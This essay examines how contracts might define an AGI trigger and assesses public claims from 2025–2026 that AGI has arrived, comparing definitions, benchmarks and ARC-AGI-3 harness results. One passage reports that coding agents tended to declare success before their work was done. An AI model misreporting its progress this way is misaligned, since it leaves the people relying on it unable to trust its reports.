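Other industries have learned which contract triggers work. Investors in catastrophe bonds lose money if a disaster happens. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* describes how these bonds moved towards triggers that anyone can observe. A trigger based on wind speed at a named location causes fewer disputes than one based on the insurance industry's total losses or a government's decision to declare an emergency. When one drug company buys another, part of the price may depend on whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date.

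A precise trigger can miss the event it was written for, as when a hurricane flattens a town but misses the gauge. A benchmark can fail to measure the ability the buyer cares about. Biotech companies have a regulator that examines the drug itself, but no public body certifies that an AI system can do a researcher's job, so anyone who wants such a trigger has to pay for a test.

If the contract doesn't really depend on ability, a date is better. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted to know how long one would pay the other, and "through 2030" answers that. Where ability does matter, the drafter has several choices to make:

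1. **Trigger.** Name the ability that changes what the contract is worth to the parties. A company that licenses a model to write software doesn't need to know whether the model can do nursing.
2. **Evidence.** Say which systems the judge may test. A developer may keep its best model for internal use, and a test of released products would miss it.
3. **Judge.** Name an institution and a replacement, and let either side ask for a decision. Under the October 2025 agreement, only OpenAI could start the process.
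4. **Deadline.** Choose a date on which the obligation ends whatever has happened. Amazon's commitment to invest would have expired on 31 December 2028.
5. **Unclear evidence.** Decide in advance who bears the cost of doubt. A safety commitment can adopt the stricter safeguards, but a commercial contract has no safe side, since whatever protects one party costs the other.

Suppose a developer licenses its models to a customer at a low price, and both agree that the licence should end once the models can do AI research by themselves. They could write:

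> Either company may request a test once a year. An institute named in this contract will give the developer's best system, released or not, 100 secret research projects and compare the results with the work of senior researchers the institute has hired. If the system matches them on 85 or more projects, the licence ends after 90 days. If it matches them on 75 to 84, the licence continues, the customer pays its fees into an account neither company controls, and the institute repeats the test within six months with new projects. In the second test, a score of 80 or more ends the licence. The licence ends on 31 December 2032 in any case.

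The range from 75 to 84 allows for luck. If a system has an 80% chance of success on each project, and the projects are independent, its score will typically vary by about four projects between tests (the square root of 100 × 0.8 × 0.2). With a single cut-off at 80, one lucky result could end the licence. The account gives the developer less to gain from delay, because it can't spend the disputed fees while the institute repeats the test.

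The developer would still want its system to pass so that it could charge more, and it might train the system on projects like the institute's. The customer would want the system to fail and might argue that the human researchers had too little time. Both disputes would be about particular projects, which the institute could examine without anyone having to decide what AGI is.

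## Judging a claim that AGI has arrived

A contract can name someone to decide whether AGI has arrived, but anyone can claim publicly that it has without such a ruling. Several prominent people have made that claim since April 2025. They were talking about different systems, and most didn't define AGI.

### o3, April 2025

When OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that he thought it was AGI, "seriously". Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025) suggests testing this by asking the model lots of questions, then asking yourself how much smarter you had expected AGI to be. Cowen dismissed benchmarks and suggested that people might know AGI when they see it, as they do pornography. In a follow-up, quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), he wrote that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast array of topics. He admitted that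 simple questions could still trick it, and said he didn't mind if others didn't want to call it AGI.

Cowen's test compares a model with what the user expected, so two people can run it on the same model and get opposite results. It also covers only answering questions, which a system could do very well without being able to finish a week's work. But Cowen thought AGI was "not much of a social event" and didn't expect securities prices to move, so a reader who took him to mean AI that could replace most workers would have misunderstood him.

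The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied the next day in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*. He accused Cowen of lowering the standard for AGI by ignoring every published definition, including the classic one, on which AGI can do anything cognitive that a human can. He also complained that Cowen hadn't explained why o3 met his criterion when earlier models hadn't. Both complaints are fair. Marcus also cited a test in which o3 got only about 87% of a set of addition problems right. That result counts against o3 on the classic definition, but not on a definition that requires competence at only *most* tasks.

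Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, was less certain than either of them. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he says he doesn't know whether o3 is AGI, given the problems with the definition. He suggests the term "Jagged AGI" for a system that is superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but so unreliable that it often takes a human expert to tell where it can be trusted.

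### Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025

RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026) describes a new consensus among technology commenters on X at the end of 2025 that AGI had arrived. Anthropic had updated its programming tool, Claude Code, which could now complete complex tasks much more reliably and with less supervision. The commenters reasoned that a system that can program a computer can do almost any work that people do on one.

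Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked in the White House earlier that year, thought that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, more or less satisfied the definition in OpenAI's charter. Unlike Cowen, he had named a standard that other people could check. In *Among the Agents*, a longer account in Hyperdimensional, he says more cautiously that coding agents meet "some definitions" of AGI, and he calls them "infant AGI". Within a month he had used them to automate his invoices, replicate three machine-learning papers and build a model that predicts American corn yields. But they tended to report success too early, so he made them write plans and list ways to verify each feature. OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous" systems, and agents that need this much management hardly qualify.

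Cotra disagreed with Ball in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She pointed out that Opus 4.5 still couldn't do some useful cognitive work, such as running a vending machine at a profit, and that AI agents were worse than people at learning on the job. But she wasn't much interested in arguing about the word, because "AGI" now "practically begs to be watered down". She preferred to ask when AI systems could keep the power on, make new chips and go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that they could within ten years. She suspects that many people who say AGI is already here would find that view crazy, which would mean they disagree with her about the future of AI as well as the definition of AGI.

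Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied to Ball that people still earned most wages and that labour productivity hadn't jumped by half. He would expect a jump that large if AI outperformed humans at most valuable work. Ball answered that models had been this good for only a very short time. That is a good answer to an argument from present statistics alone, but Greenblatt also doubted that wider adoption of Opus 4.5 would cause such a jump. Ball disagreed, saying that the raw capability was already there and that the remaining work was to build products around it and spread them. Their dispute was therefore about what the model could do once it was widely used, which the statistics of the time couldn't settle.

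Sam Altman proposed at about the same time that everyone agree that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world much so far. In the podcast interview, quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*, he explained that "we never defined that", although OpenAI had defined AGI in 2018. He then suggested a definition of superintelligence that is unusually clear about the human comparison group. The system must do a better job than any person, even one with AI to help, as President of the United States, head of a major company or scientist in charge of a very large laboratory.

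### The academic case, February 2026

The most careful argument came from four professors at the University of California San Diego, in a comment that *Nature* had invited. They were Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to data science. Their argument, as Johnson summarises it for the university, has four steps:

1. General intelligence requires breadth (abilities in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within them).
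2. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike way of thinking. Nor does it require superintelligence.
3. We should judge machines by the kinds of evidence we use for people. The lowest tier of evidence is ordinary conversation. The next is expert performance, such as an olympiad gold medal and doctoral-level work in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve.
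4. The leading language models have reached the first two tiers, so they have general intelligence if individual humans do.

Chen and his colleagues also answer several objections. They say that models can be intelligent even though they make things up, because people have false memories too. In their view, intelligence doesn't require a body, since the physicist Stephen Hawking could barely move and nobody doubted his intelligence, and it doesn't require autonomy either.

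The third step is the weakest, because evidence that works for people, such as an olympiad medal, is less reliable for a jagged system. The professors could reply that they rely on results from many domains, which helps but doesn't rule out serious gaps in others. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, concluded in early 2026 that AI was "impressively general, but not yet AGI", because it was still worse than almost everyone at some cognitive tasks. He and the professors could agree about every test result, but they disagree about whether a general intelligence can have such gaps.

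Others made the claim with less argument. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said "We've achieved AGI" in March (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*). According to Semafor, the physicist who invented the term had recently said the same. That was presumably Gubrud, whose 1997 definition required systems that could replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. He would still need to show that a system can do that.

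### GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended his 3 September briefing on GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. The company didn't officially call Astra AGI, according to Android Authority.

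Brockman linked the AGI era to Astra's ability to use a computer as a person would, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets. He had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but now thought it had come in bits and pieces (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). Gizmodo quotes him telling reporters that when people look back and ask when AGI was created, "it's going to be about this time". This is a prediction about what people will say later, so nobody can check it yet.

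On 6 September Huang wrote that AGI had arrived, which The Next Web (2026) calls the flattest statement yet about a specific model from the chief executive of so large a company. He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, after deleting a post that gave the figure as 300,000. TechSpot (2026) notes that this was his second declaration of the year, and that in March he had cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He plainly did, because Nvidia sells the chips. That is a reason to check his claim, but it doesn't make the claim false, and Cowen, who doesn't sell chips, made a similar one. The more serious problem is that neither Huang nor Brockman specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA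 CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out.

The number most often quoted in support of these claims was Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the test made of small games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores, because the result depends on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, where it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% with an adapter that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next.

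Many reports mistakenly compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% of OpenAI's previous model, which had used the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's earlier coverage made this mistake. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in about two months. ARC Prize called Astra a major milestone but said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI.

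*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, applies a definition that the firm had published 13 months earlier. Neither Huang nor Brockman did this. But the first stage of Forrester's AGI only has to be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision, whereas OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

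### How to check a claim

These disputes would be shorter if people went through the same few steps each time:

1. Recover the definition from the speaker's own words. If they gave none, choose a published one and say so.
2. Split it into requirements that could each fail separately.
3. Find recent evidence for each requirement, about the system in question.
4. Mark each requirement as met, not met or untested. A system has to meet all of them.
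5. Look for choices that the definition leaves open, and see whether the verdict changes with them.

The original wording of a definition is worth checking because even careful reporters change it. Forlini recalls OpenAI's definition as a system that can do *all* economically valuable work at least as well as humans, but the charter uses the words "most" and "outperform". Anyone using Forlini's version could reject a system because it did worse than humans at a single job.

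The third step rules out some of the most impressive evidence of 2026. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that Alpöge used an unreleased model and prompted it patiently. The proof is excellent evidence about what AI can do, but it doesn't show that the models on sale in December could do the same, or that any model could do it without a mathematician.

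### The best public models of December 2026

The strongest publicly available models are OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4. Four definitions cover most of what people mean when they say AGI or transformative AI has arrived.

**Outperforming people at most economically valuable work.** OpenAI's charter requires an AGI to be highly autonomous and to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In mathematics, publicly available models clearly outperform nearly everyone. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) mentions a 16-year-old who solved open problems in combinatorics with an AI pipeline on her laptop. But it also says human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. In software, too, AI still falls short of replacing people. Kokotajlo's middle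 estimate in August was that AI made coding twice as fast, far below the twentyfold speed-up he expects when AI can replace the engineers.

Physical work is a bigger obstacle. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested language models on ten tasks using a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, which isn't reliable enough for a job such as building or nursing.

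Whether this matters depends on how we measure "most". Suppose again that desk jobs make up 40% of working hours and 55% of wages. If we count hours, no system can meet the definition through desk work alone. If we count wages, a system can, but it has to outperform people at about 91% of desk work (50 divided by 55) with little supervision. Nobody has tested the models on anything like that range of jobs, but they still need supervision in research and programming, which suggests they would fail.

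**Matching people on most cognitive tasks.** Google DeepMind's definition is much easier to meet, because it leaves out physical work and doesn't mention autonomy. If "humans" means typical adults and "most" means more than half, today's models probably meet it. They write, calculate, program, translate and answer specialist questions better than a typical adult, and Astra can now operate ordinary software. The remaining doubt is which tasks to count. A list with many tasks that involve remembering colleagues or learning a job over several months would favour people.

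If "humans" means the leading experts in each field, the requirement is untested. DeepMind's procedure would compare models with a sample of adults on ten faculties, but several of those faculties still lacked good tests in March. Hassabis's stricter version requires *all* the cognitive abilities that people have, so a single clear gap would be enough to reject a claim that AGI has arrived.

**Learning new skills as efficiently as people.** ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. To measure efficiency, the foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games. Its baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it. With the adapter, Astra beat that baseline on 96% of levels and needed about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize's *Results* lists later scores of 100% for GPT-6.2,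 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. It lists the September version of Astra at 99.95%, so the later scores probably come from runs with an adapter too.

The verdict changes if efficiency is measured by cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost almost $19,000. Even if the run had covered 100 games, each would have cost $188, about 15 times the $12.78 that ARC Prize paid a person to attempt one. Prior experience is another problem, because Astra had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

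These games also test much less than "any skill". ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Forrester adds that what Astra learns in a game "dies with the run", whereas a person who learns a game can still play it the next day.

**Transforming the economy.** If AI counts as transformative only once it has caused a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, today's models don't qualify. In the US Census Bureau's survey, about a quarter of American businesses were using AI by December 2026. In September, Fortune described computer use by AI as still not a mainstream part of most people's work. The world economy is growing at close to its usual 3% a year, while Cotra's definition requires roughly 20–30%.

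Cotra's definition assumes that people use the software wherever it is profitable, so slow adoption is not evidence that the models fail its growth requirement. Their weakness at physical work is some evidence, since much of the economy consists of such work. But the requirement remains untested until economists estimate how much growth the models could cause without doing physical work.

| Definition | Easier reading | Verdict | Harder reading | Verdict |
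|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforms people at most valuable work | Work counted by wages | Probably not met | Work counted by hours | Not met |
| Matches people on most cognitive tasks | Typical adults, more than half of tasks | Probably met | Leading experts | Untested |
| Learns new skills as efficiently as people | Fewest actions, in unfamiliar games | Met | Any skill, at a human's cost | Not met |
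| Transforms the economy | Could cause tenfold growth | Untested | Has caused it | Not met |

So a person who says in December 2026 that AGI exists may well be right by Google DeepMind's definition and is almost certainly wrong by OpenAI's. By the definitions in the second and third rows, the claim could be right or wrong, depending on a choice that each definition leaves open. In the first row, the choice between wages and hours will matter more as models improve at desk work.

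### Two accusations about the bar

People who say that AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of changing the standard. The *AI effect* is the tendency to decide that a task never required intelligence once a machine can do it. Chess is the usual example. People considered it a supreme test of intellect, but after Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, many dismissed the machine's play as mere calculation. Forrester likewise says that the industry has been extending the definition of AGI for years.

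Sceptics accuse companies and their admirers of the reverse. Marcus said that Cowen had redefined AGI as whatever Cowen decreed it to be. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the meaning of the term "has slipped" since the days when it appeared only in technical papers. Companies have reasons to use the term loosely. A launch gets more attention when the company uses the term, and for some years a declaration of AGI would also have changed OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

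Both accusations can be true of the same person. Altman treated the old standard as met without checking it against the charter, and in the same interview proposed a much higher standard for superintelligence. But changing a standard isn't always dishonest, because some tests turn out to be bad.

### The Turing test as an example

In March 2025 researchers in San Diego found that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they took the actual humans for human. Hardly anyone concluded that GPT-4.5 was AGI. Was this the AI effect, or had people found a real fault in the test? Four questions help to decide:

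1. *Did anyone raise the objection before a machine passed?* Yes. Searle argued in 1980 that a program could behave as if it understood without understanding anything, and Nilsson proposed his employment test in 2005. Someone who relied on the Turing test until 2025 and then dropped it has more explaining to do than someone who had agreed with Nilsson all along.
2. *Is there a fault that doesn't depend on who passed?* Yes. If judges find a machine more human than people, they must be responding to something other than what real people have. The test also says little about whether a system can do a job or carry out a long plan.
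3. *Could people pass the new standard?* Most people can learn a job, so they would pass a test based on employment. They wouldn't pass a test that forbade all mistakes.
4. *Does the critic say what would satisfy them now?* Nilsson did. Someone who says only that the machine "isn't really thinking" has left the bar free to move again.

Replacing the Turing test with a test like Nilsson's is therefore a justified revision. GPT-4.5's result still has some value, since holding a convincing conversation was once far beyond any program.

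The same questions apply when someone lowers the bar for AGI. Chen and his colleagues drop the requirement of a body for a reason unrelated to any product launch, and the example of Hawking shows that we already judge people's intelligence without requiring physical ability. If Brockman meant that skilful computer use is enough for AGI, he would need to explain why autonomy and the ability to do most of the world's work are no longer required, which he did not do.

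ARC Prize's decision not to call Astra AGI was consistent with what one of ARC-AGI-3's developers had said while the test was still unsolved. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Lukas Donkers said that solving it "doesn't mean we have AGI". He claimed only that an unsolved test showed we didn't have it. ARC Prize wasn't accused of raising the bar, but a reader might suspect it of doing so, because Semafor had described the test as one that would warn when true AGI arrived. Astra's result removed Donkers's reason for saying that AGI hadn't arrived, but it wasn't enough to show that it had.

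The foundation did loosen one rule. At launch, the test's official leaderboard excluded custom harnesses because the foundation wanted to measure the model, not the skill of the people who built software around it. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. After Astra, ARC Prize began to report scores with a company's own adapter too. This seems justified, because the adapter manages a model's memory in general and contains no strategies for the games. ARC Prize still publishes the stricter score.

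The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has started a similar argument about the word "proof". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, which they say the AI's work doesn't. Some philosophers said much the same when a computer helped to prove the four-colour theorem in 1976. The concern is reasonable, because mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true. But the Lean proof checker has verified every step, so the new definition changes only what we call the achievement, not whether the hypothesis is true or whether an AI found the argument that establishes it.

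*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the hypothesis was the mathematical result people most often named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. According to Yudkowsky, forecasters a week before the proof still expected it in 2035. People who had named it as a warning sign now have to take it seriously or explain why it was a bad sign. But proving the hypothesis was never a definition of AGI, and a system that can do so might still be unable to do other tasks, such as running a vending machine.
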